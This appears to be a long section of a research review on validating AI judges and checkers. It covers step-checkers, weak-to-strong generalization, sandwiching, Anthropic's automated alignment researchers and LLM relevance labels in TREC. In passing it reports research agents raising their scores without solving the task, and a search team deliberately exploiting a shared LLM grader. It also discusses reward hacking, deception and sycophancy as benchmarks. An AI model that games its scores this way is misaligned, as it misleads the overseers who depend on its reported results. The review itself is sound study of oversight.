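The checker trained on the team's answer-key labels scored highest on the Best-of-8 test, which also uses an answer key for grading. On the human-labeled test, it scored 16 points lower than the checker trained on human labels, which had trained on less than a third as many solutions. The checkers' Best-of-8 scores differ by less than two points, and all are below the 66.2 that the team got without a checker by taking the most common answer.

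The checker trained on human labels may have had an advantage on ProcessBench if the people who made the two datasets had similar ideas of what counts as an error. That can't explain why training on the language model's labels also worked better than training on the answer key's, since both sets of labels covered the same 860,000 solutions.

On grade-school problems, the checker trained on the team's answer-key labels had a better ProcessBench score than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2. On olympiad problems, it scored much worse, 19.4 against 50.7, and accepted only 41% of the sound solutions, while the checker trained on human labels accepted 87%. This would be expected if many sound steps on hard problems had been marked as incorrect because the model couldn't finish the solution. A researcher who validated the method on easy problems would have reached the wrong conclusion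 about hard ones, even within mathematics.

Grading by the answer key also misses errors in solutions that reach the right answer. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct final answer but a wrong step. Math-Shepherd's step-checker found the error in 14% of them, averaged over four sets of problems, and the checker trained on PRM800K found it in 38%. Best-of-8 counts all these solutions as successes, so a checker that spots the error can score lower for doing so. Several published step-checkers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests they had mostly learned to grade the answer.

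Labels from the answer key were still useful when combined with the language model's labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the answer-key method and the language model agreed about where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting checker did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the language model's labels. A final version, trained on a larger filtered dataset, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 on Best-of-8, higher than any checker in the table on both tests. The team needed the human-labeled test to find the problem and confirm the fix.

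### Is there a general skill of judging?

Developers can reply that problems with answer keys are practice for judging in general. To choose the right solution, a judge has to read closely, test claims and avoid favoring solutions for their length or formatting, and these habits should also help it judge an essay or a business plan. This is plausible, particularly for errors of fact and logic, which occur in every kind of writing, but less so for tone, taste or usefulness, because training on answer keys never rewards a judge for noticing them.

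A direct test would be to train a judge only on oracle labels and measure its agreement with people on open-ended tasks before and after training. None of the judge studies discussed so far in this section did that. *JURIST* gives some reason for caution, because Qin and colleagues found it hard to transfer a judge even from older programming problems to newer ones, a much smaller change than moving from programming to essays. They used a small set of more recent problems to decide how much to weight each training example, which raised accuracy on hard problems by 2.6 points.

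Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a related experiment on models that answer questions rather than on judges. They tested whether training on checkable problems improves conversation, and vice versa. Earlier comparisons had changed the prompts and the type of reward together, so nobody could tell which was responsible for the results. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately, starting each run from the same 4-billion-parameter model and using 5,000 prompts and the same training algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from checking the final answer against a reference or from a preference-trained reward model that never saw a reference answer.

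| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Reference answer | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Academic subjects | Reference answer | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Academic subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, so the defenders are right that something transfers to conversation. But training on chat prompts with a reward model brought it to 61.2. More checkable data didn't seem to help, since a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many academic questions scored 30.3. Training on chat, by contrast, gave almost the same mathematics score as training on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already have learned something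 about correctness from preferences.

Language models graded the conversations, and the study had no human participants. The main grader was Qwen2-72B. When the researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the scores fell to 8.9 for training on mathematics with reference answers, 11.4 for academic subjects with reference answers, and 21.9 for chat with the reward model. The order stayed the same, but chat training's lead over mathematics shrank from 31 points to 13. Chat training also stayed ahead on a second benchmark after a correction for length and formatting. Still, the reward model and both graders may favor qualities that people don't, which would exaggerate the benefit of training on that reward model. The study gives good evidence that rewarding correct answers teaches only part of what model graders favor in conversation, but the researchers did not measure how much of that people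 favor too.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that training on checkable problems works but argue that many published gains are too large. Some papers give the trained model more attempts per problem than the original model gets, and some test on problems that may have been in the training data. When Tu and colleagues reran published models under matched conditions, one model's score on a mathematics competition differed from the published figure by 7.9 points. They also warn that small changes to a judge's prompt or settings can shift scores by as much as the gains researchers report.

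Yin and colleagues' mathematics results partly answer this challenge. On competition problems, their trained models beat the original at every number of attempts up to 32, so the gains didn't come only from extra tries. But most of the study used a Qwen model, and other researchers have found that even random rewards can improve some Qwen models' mathematics scores. If almost any reward helps such a model, the near tie between the reward model and the answer key on mathematics is weaker evidence of how well the reward model judges answers.

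Tu and colleagues also describe a tendency to guess that could make transfer harmful. A reward that gives nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" makes guessing worthwhile. In one comparison, a 14-billion-parameter model left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning to reason left only 103. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was 12.5% for the original and 10.0% for the trained version. A much larger DeepSeek model, however, became both more accurate and more willing to answer. Someone asking about a medicine would usually prefer an admission of ignorance to a confident guess, but a judge trained on pairs of right and wrong answers never has to compare the two.

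A judge's agreement with an oracle can also vary from one checkable subject to another. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, graded the same saved answers from each model in different ways. On mathematics, three programs and two language-model judges all showed that training had raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts by 28 to 33 points. Their estimates for any one model differed by at most 1.1 points, though the judges had the reference answers, which made agreement easier. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the stronger judge scored two untrained models 5 to 9 points higher than the tests did. Across all the programming problems, both judges scored the original model above 95%, which left almost no room to detect an improvement. Validating these judges on mathematics would have given good reason to trust them on that subject, but would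 have been misleading about their reliability on programming.

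## Weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research

A judge trained on answer keys learns from the same kind of label later used to test it. Researchers can avoid this overlap by keeping the correct answers out of training, tuning and selection, and using them only for the final test. AI safety researchers use this design to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do. It can give strong evidence, but the answers are easier to hide from the model in training than from whoever is developing the method.

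### Sandwiching

In *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) observed that GPT-3 had absorbed a great deal of medical knowledge but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. She asked how people could get its best advice when they might not recognize it. Her proposal, called sandwiching, is to find a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group, such as people with no medical training, tries to supervise the model well enough that it matches the judgments of the more capable group, such as doctors. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the training should use no data from the experts.

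Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could replace the experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialized exam questions. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of a 5,000-word story, and participants had only five minutes to answer each of its questions. Five people worked on each set. The researchers excluded one person from each group who, working alone, did much better than the others and better than the model, because the design requires people who need help.

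| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of participants with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The participants beat the model's best score by about ten points on both sets, so they weren't just copying it. This matters because copying can look like good supervision. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a judge who believes whatever the model says. If the model is usually truthful, the judge will usually be right without overseeing anything. They propose measuring how much more credit a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Computing this measure also requires known answers, and they acknowledge that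 methods that do well on their benchmark may work only where such answers exist.

Bowman and colleagues partly revealed the oracle by showing participants the correct answer after each question, so that people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This seems to have had little effect on accuracy, which rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But as the researchers point out, it spared participants the hard task of deciding when a method had become reliable enough to use. They might have decided poorly, since even at its highest possible confidence, the combined vote was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% of the time on QuALITY.

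### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Experiments with people are slow, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the weak human supervisor with a weak model. Their procedure at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. It makes many mistakes, and its accuracy is the weak performance.
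2. Train a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

They hoped that the student would do better than its teacher. A large model may already understand the task from its earlier training, in which case the weak labels only need to show it which task to do. To measure success, they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives as:

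$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%. The PGR is $(75-60)/(80-60) = 0.75$, so the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as a model trained on correct labels, which in this example would still be wrong 20% of the time.

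All three accuracies in the formula are measured against the oracle's correct labels, which are also used to train the ceiling model and, in most of these experiments, the weak teacher. A poorly trained ceiling model also raises the student's PGR. If careless training had left the ceiling at 76%, the same student would have a PGR of 0.94. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have these labels for tasks that people can't evaluate, and say they used them for scientific purposes.

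The experiment isn't circular, because the student learns only from the weak labels and can score poorly on the test. Students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap on chess puzzles, though the largest students often recovered more than half of it on 22 language datasets. Adding a reward for the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's, raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and largest student.

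The worst results came from predicting which chatbot replies people preferred, the task closest to replacing human feedback. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Weak to Strong Generalization*, acknowledges that the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". Letting the student first read the conversations, without the preference labels, raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even so, a method that works well on tasks with right and wrong answers may do much worse on preferences.

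In one experiment, students began to copy their teachers' mistakes as training went on, so stopping early helped. On the language datasets, using the correct labels to choose when to stop gave a PGR about 0.10 higher than using the weak labels. Burns and colleagues call this use of correct labels "cheating" and don't count it as a valid method. They checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets.

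They also list ways in which the experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model:

- **Copying mistakes may be easier.** Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they could learn to reproduce human errors. Before they saw the weak labels, the students had no specific training in imitating weak models, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes.
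- **Useful knowledge may be harder to bring out.** The students had read large amounts of human writing, including text related to many of the test tasks. No such record of superhuman performance may exist.
- **The errors may be different.** Weak models may not make the kinds of mistakes that people make when a task is beyond them.
- **The models may be different.** Nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models or how those models will generalize.

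The first two differences could make the published results too optimistic. A small experiment gave some reassurance about the second, because an old image classifier successfully taught a stronger vision model that had never seen image labels. For the third, the researchers suggest having third graders supervise a strong model and checking whether the results look similar.

Later work hasn't removed the gap between students of weak teachers and models trained on correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes the gap as persistent and tries to close it by learning which weak labels to trust. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its mathematical framework, training on weak labels doesn't generally lead to the right answer even with unlimited data, because the labels are biased.

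### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could find better weak-to-strong methods by themselves. Each copy could propose ideas, write code, train models and share its findings with the others. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large.

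The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. The training data came from two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set contained more examples from both, plus items from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which mostly test whether an answer is correct rather than whether people like it.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000 of computing, or $22 per agent-hour. The efforts weren't equivalent because the people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The researchers also gave the agents some help by assigning each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without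 these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached a PGR almost three times the human one.

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions for the test items to a remote server, which returned a PGR score but not the labels. Agents could query the server as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that, as a result, "essentially our test set is a validation set". Developers use a validation set to choose between methods and a separate test set to measure the winner, but here the same items were used for both.

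The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected.

Two further tests used data that had not guided the search. The researchers took the agents' two best methods for chat and applied them to judging answers to mathematics and programming problems. They could adjust the settings but not change the methods.

| Method | Chat, used in the search | Mathematics | Programming |
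|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second best | not stated | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

The best method clearly learned something that applies beyond the chat data, and even its programming score was twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second method relied heavily on the student's initial guesses, which were much weaker for programming. If the researchers used correct labels to adjust the settings, these scores are somewhat optimistic, because someone without those labels couldn't have made the same adjustments.

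The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training system, and a dataset of preferences for helpful replies. The method compares the strong model's initial preference between replies with the weak teacher's label to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong. It then corrects the labels, trains the student, and repeats the process using the student's predictions. On Sonnet 4, it improved the score by 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for them would help.

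Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method the trial used. The announcement calls it the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report gives its PGR on the original task as 0.78. If the technical report is right, the trial doesn't show how well the method that scored 0.97 would have worked. The trial is the only one of these tests run on a model that Anthropic sells, and it found no reliable improvement.

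### Was the oracle still hidden?

In the intended setup, the student was trained without correct labels. The agents searching for a method still relied on those labels indirectly, because the server used them to compute the scores that the agents used to decide which ideas to keep. People supervising a model on a task with no known answers would have no server that could provide such scores.

Luck alone can't explain the agents' result. Suppose the test set had 1,000 items, the gap between weak performance and ceiling was 20 points, and an agent tried 100 methods that were each truly 75% accurate. Chance would typically move each score by about 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the luckiest method would score about 3.4 points too high, which would add 0.17 to its PGR. Real methods share many errors, which makes the effect smaller. A bias of 0.17 would be substantial, but it is much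 smaller than the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

The greater concern is that the agents could keep adapting their methods to these datasets and models. Anthropic reports that the agents tend to do this and that their methods may therefore fail elsewhere. The score of 0.97 is good evidence that agents can improve a method when they have a reliable score to aim for. The mathematics and programming results are better evidence about supervision without an oracle, because the agents had already chosen the methods.

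Burns and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale when they repeatedly consulted the correct labels. Automation makes it much worse, because agents can try more ideas in a week than a few people could, and every comparison reuses the test set. The correct labels have to stay hidden from the whole process that chooses the method, including the people and agents running it.

### The August follow-up

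Anthropic's next experiment kept some of its tests hidden. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (here, abandoning the truth to agree with a user). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each proposed method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

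The agents tried to improve three to five public benchmarks for each behavior. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

This measure resembles PGR but uses a perfect score instead of a trained ceiling. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if even one benchmark does not improve. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal.

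Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per behavior out of the agents' reach and never mentioned it to them. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method that scored highest on the benchmarks the agents could use beat the untrained model. This improves on the April design. The researchers then used each hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, which they point out made it a validation set for that choice. The further tests used larger models and Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and another grades the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison.

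The outcomes are still proxies. Some benchmarks grade answers by fixed rules, while others use a language model. In the Petri tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the investigator and the grader. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that it measured roughly the right thing, but the main results include no human ratings of the finished models.

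In the follow-up, 28 experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Their check for side effects was fairly weak. They rejected a method if it clearly harmed a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The web version of the report has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

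In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic acknowledges that Petri measures only a stand-in for real misbehavior. The 65% is also partly circular evidence, because the agent used Petri to guide its search, trying to raise the same score that the researchers reported as its success.

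### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that this kind of success justifies trusting agents with harder parts of safety research. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as raising a PGR score, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. A fuzzy task may still be easy to supervise, such as checking whether a photograph contains a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

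An example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release. Researchers can't let a dangerous system cause serious harm to see what happens, so they test it in artificial situations and judge what the results imply. They must also combine many pieces of evidence. Ten studies may all find that a system is safe, but if they share a mistaken assumption, they can all be wrong. Treating them as independent would make researchers far too confident.

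Training agents on human approval won't fix this, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because approval on these tasks doesn't mean the work is correct. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, even if the agents aren't deceiving anyone. Scientists normally correct such errors over time, as physicists did when they abandoned the idea that light travels through an ether. With a dangerous AI system, they might not correct the error until after the system is released.

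Developers could instead train agents on easier tasks and hope that the ability transfers. For example, an agent might learn to design better honesty tests by predicting the results of existing ones. But developers can't measure whether the training worked if nobody can tell which new designs are good. Good performance on creative writing doesn't show that the ability transfers to tasks like this, because people can usually recognize good writing even if they can't define it.

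Anthropic's researchers are more optimistic. Wen and colleagues conclude that automating research with a measurable outcome is already practical, and that the main difficulty is now designing measures on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting flaws in the measures. Anthropic also suggests that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to evaluate tasks that people struggle to judge. Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that their experiments are comparatively safe because results are judged by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible person. That holds for benchmarks with fixed rules, but a language model that grades answers can be fallible too.

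The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that existing tests can measure, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that training on easier tasks might work if researchers understood generalization well enough to predict it. They disagree about how much success on measurable tasks should count as evidence for tasks that can't be measured. Cotra had argued that a supervision technique that works across several subjects, and for people of several ability levels, would have a good chance of still working beyond the level of the best experts. Her argument is reasonable, but the April results don't yet meet its condition. The best method did well on mathematics but only partly succeeded on programming, the second-best failed on programming, and the production trial found no clear gain.

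How well weak-to-strong results apply to human supervision depends largely on whether human errors on hard tasks resemble those of a small language model. If human errors are scattered and hard to imitate, a strong student may ignore them and use what it already knows. If people consistently favor a persuasive but mistaken argument, the student could easily learn that preference, and people checking its work would approve. Weak-to-strong experiments could test this by using labels from people who lack the relevant expertise and keeping the experts' verdicts hidden until the end. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tests of this general kind, as well as tests on completed research projects whose results the agents haven't seen.

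## Language models as relevance assessors for search engines

Weak-to-strong experiments test a model against correct answers it never saw in training. In search engine research, some teams now let a language model write the labels that count as correct. This saves weeks of human work, and the model's labels often rank search systems in nearly the same order as human labels do. The method works much less well when the search systems use similar models to choose their results.

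### How researchers evaluate a search engine

The standard method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run every year since 1991. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes the steps:

1. Organizers fix a collection of documents and a set of topics, each describing what someone wants to know.
2. Research teams run their search systems on every topic and submit ranked lists of documents.
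3. Organizers pool the top documents from all the lists.
4. The person who wrote a topic reads its pool and labels each document's relevance, often on a scale from 0 to 3. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.
5. A formula scores each list using the labels, and the average scores rank the systems.

The labeling typically takes six contractors two to four weeks. A common formula for the scores is NDCG, which gives more weight to documents near the top. If $g_i$ is the label of the document in position $i$, then

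$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible list}}$$

Researchers usually compare two sets of relevance labels by checking whether both sets rank the search systems in the same order. A common measure of this agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and rankings that disagree on 10% of pairs score 0.8.

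People often disagree about which documents are relevant, but a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees found that this hardly affects the ranking of search systems. Soboroff and two colleagues then asked how bad the labels could get before the ranking changed. They marked random documents from the pools as relevant, and the best systems looked like the worst. Later researchers explained that systems score well on such labels by finding the same documents as other systems, so the best systems score poorly because they find documents that the others miss.

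### Do model labels rank systems as people do?

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models alongside expert human labelers to label relevance since late 2022. Microsoft chose a prompt whose labels agreed with feedback from the people who had made the searches, and found that the model matched those people better than outside labelers did. This is a good argument for model labels, because a hired labeler can only guess what somebody else was looking for.

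Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) reproduced Bing's method as an open-source tool, *UMBRELA*, which prompts a language model to grade a passage's relevance to a query on a scale from 0 to 3. They reported high correlations on TREC data from 2019 to 2023.

A stronger test came in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages for a language model to use in its answer. The queries were new, so no model could have seen their labels in training. The organizers compared fully human labels with UMBRELA's labels and with two mixtures. In one, UMBRELA filtered the passages before people labeled them, and in the other, people corrected UMBRELA's labels. The system rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and on human labels had a tau of 0.89, which means they disagreed on about one pair of systems in 18. The mixtures did no better, so the organizers concluded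 that UMBRELA could replace people for ranking systems.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) rejects that conclusion. Some of the 75 systems were so weak that almost any labels would have put them at the bottom. Among the top 20, tau fell to 0.51, which means that UMBRELA's labels and human labels ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. The top system under UMBRELA's labels was fifth under human labels, which put UMBRELA's sixth-ranked system first. Some of this disagreement could be chance, since people labeled only 27 of the 301 queries. But a researcher who claims to have built the best system needs reliable comparisons among the top systems.

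Automatic labels can also produce a good ranking of search systems when many of the labels are wrong. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on older TREC data. On the four-point scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than people had, and only 5% to 12% lower. Their confidence was about the same for wrong labels as for right ones. High grades needn't change a ranking if every system benefits equally, but earlier work had found that models overrate irrelevant passages containing words from the query, which would favor systems that match words. In the 2025 track, five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best sets' agreement with human labels was only 0.30 to 0.34.

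### The labeling model as a ceiling

Soboroff's main objection would apply even to a very good labeling model. A system that ranks documents in the order of their labels gets the highest possible score. If a new system finds a relevant document that the labeling model wrongly marked irrelevant, it loses credit for being right. Human labels impose the same limit, but Soboroff accepts it because human performance is the ideal that search engines aim for.

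A simplified example shows when the ceiling matters. Suppose each passage is either relevant or not, the labeling model is right about 90% of them, and a search system is right about a share $p$. If their errors are independent, the share of passages on which they agree is

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

A perfect system would score 90%. A copy of the labeling model would score 100%, although it is wrong about one passage in ten. The score rises with $p$, so the labels would correctly rank systems whose errors are independent of the labeling model's, including systems better than that model. Soboroff goes too far in concluding that the labels can measure only systems worse than the best ones available when the labels were made. His argument is strongest when systems share the labeling model's errors, which he expects to be common because the same leading models are used in search systems.

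He allows an exception for a labeling model that has information the search systems lack, for example from training on human labels for the same topics. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), the software company Canva gets a similar advantage by having a language model invent a document and a query that somebody might use to find it again. The right answer is therefore fixed before any search takes place. Canva's search system contained no language model, and the company also tested changes on real users.

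A search engine can use a model that needs a lot of computation if a lighter system first finds a few candidates and the model only ranks them, which is now common practice. This weakens another possible defense, considered in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), that the labeling model might need too much computation to use for search.

### Using the same model to rank and to grade

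That practice, called re-ranking, can make the evaluation completely circular. Suppose a system finds three passages, and the labeling model grades them 3, 2 and 0. The system ranks with the same model, so it lists them in that order and gets an NDCG of 1. If people would have graded them 0, 2 and 3, the list's NDCG under human labels is only about 0.65. The first score would be 1 whatever people thought, because the model is grading its own ranking. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues compare this to treating the top ten results of BM25, an old keyword-matching method, as the correct answers and then declaring BM25 perfect.

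A team at the University of Waterloo deliberately exploited this weakness in the 2024 track. It pooled the results of 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the resulting ranking. The entry came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. The team used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so a system can benefit without copying the grader exactly.

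Clarke and Dietz then simulated everyone doing something similar. They re-ranked every submitted list using UMBRELA's labels, scored the new lists with those labels, and compared the result with human labels.

| Systems compared | Tau, original lists | Tau, re-ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not stated | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not stated | −0.40 |

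Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but only between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels. This inflation is the clearest result. The falling taus are harder to interpret, because giving every system the same final step makes the systems more alike, and 27 queries are too few to rank systems reliably when their human scores are so close. The tau of −0.40 is based on only ten pairs of systems, and UMBRELA and people disagreed about the order of seven of them.

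Re-ranking with UMBRELA also consistently raised the systems' scores under human labels. Developers therefore have a good reason to use it even if they aren't trying to game the test, but once they do, UMBRELA is no longer a sound way to grade their systems.

Balog and colleagues found that a grader can favor language-model rankers even when the rankers use a different model from the grader. They took the 100 passages that BM25 retrieved for each query and put them in several orders, including the best order according to TREC's human labels. The table gives NDCG for the top ten passages on the 2019 data.

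| Source of the order | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| TREC's human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a smaller Google model trained for ranking | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Under Gemini's labels, both language-model rankers scored higher than the order based on human labels. But that order's score of 0.892 under human labels is circular, because the same labels determined both the order and the score. A second group of people would probably have given the order a lower score, and having such a group label the passages would show how much of the reversal comes from the model's bias.

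The cause is more likely to be that the models judge relevance in similar ways than that they prefer AI-written text. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave them slightly lower grades, if anything. This differs from preference leakage, where judges favored answers from models trained on the judges' own output.

### Less obvious failures

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* lists 14 ways evaluation with language models can go wrong, and many of them can happen without anyone using the grader directly. A team may train its search system on data the grader labeled, perhaps without knowing where the labels came from. A model may have memorized a public test's human labels, so it appears to agree with people until someone tries it on new topics. A provider may update or withdraw the model after researchers have validated it.

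Validation on old systems is a particular problem. UMBRELA agreed well with people about the systems submitted in 2024, but few of those systems used language models as graders. Researchers want to use its labels to judge the next generation of systems, and many of those will use language models this way.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues recommend reserving some models for grading and keeping them out of search systems, although models trained on much the same text may still share biases. They also want the models' labels compared with human labels every year, on new topics and recent systems. They would accept model labels in a research paper if such a comparison had been done recently and the researchers could show that the grader hadn't influenced the system.

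### Bringing people back in

The cheapest way to involve people is to have them check the model's labels. But people who see the model's answer before forming their own opinion tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong, and more so as they tire. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp effect. It is another possible explanation for the 2024 result that human corrections brought no clear benefit. The people may have had little to correct, or they may have accepted labels they would not have chosen on their own.

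One safeguard is to plant wrong labels and reward checkers for catching them. This can identify checkers who have stopped paying attention. It is less useful against plausible errors, because a randomly changed label may be much easier to spot than a mistake a good model would make.

Having people label without seeing the model's scores avoids this influence and remains the best way to measure how often the model and people agree, but it is slow and tiring. Dietz (2026) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it is hard to give one number to a long report on a complex question, and that people change their standards as they go. Other readers can't easily tell why a report got a 2 and not a 3.

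Dietz proposes instead that people write the criteria and a model apply them. Each criterion, called a nugget, is a piece of information that a response should contain or avoid. In one example, an expert reading about Mexico's avocado industry highlights a sentence about criminal groups and writes a short note. A model turns the note into a question about how rising demand for avocados has contributed to crime. The expert can edit the question, see which responses would match it, and mark it as something a response must have, should have or avoid. The model then checks every response against every nugget.

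This division of work makes it easier to see why a response scored badly. But Dietz describes a prototype and reports no test of whether it brings system rankings closer to human rankings. The expert finds nuggets by reading the systems' responses, so may miss something important that all of them left out. The model can also make mistakes when it matches nuggets to responses.

A system may also be able to guess the nuggets. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 report requests. For each, people had written 10 to 20 questions with answers, without help from a language model. A model then counted how many of the questions each report answered. When the researchers gave their own report-writing system the hidden questions, its reports covered 44% to 59% more of them. When the system also used the grader's prompts to filter its sentences, it scored between 0.97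 and 0.99 on all four measures, including whether sources supported the text. But when the researchers compared one such report with an ordinary one, they couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts.

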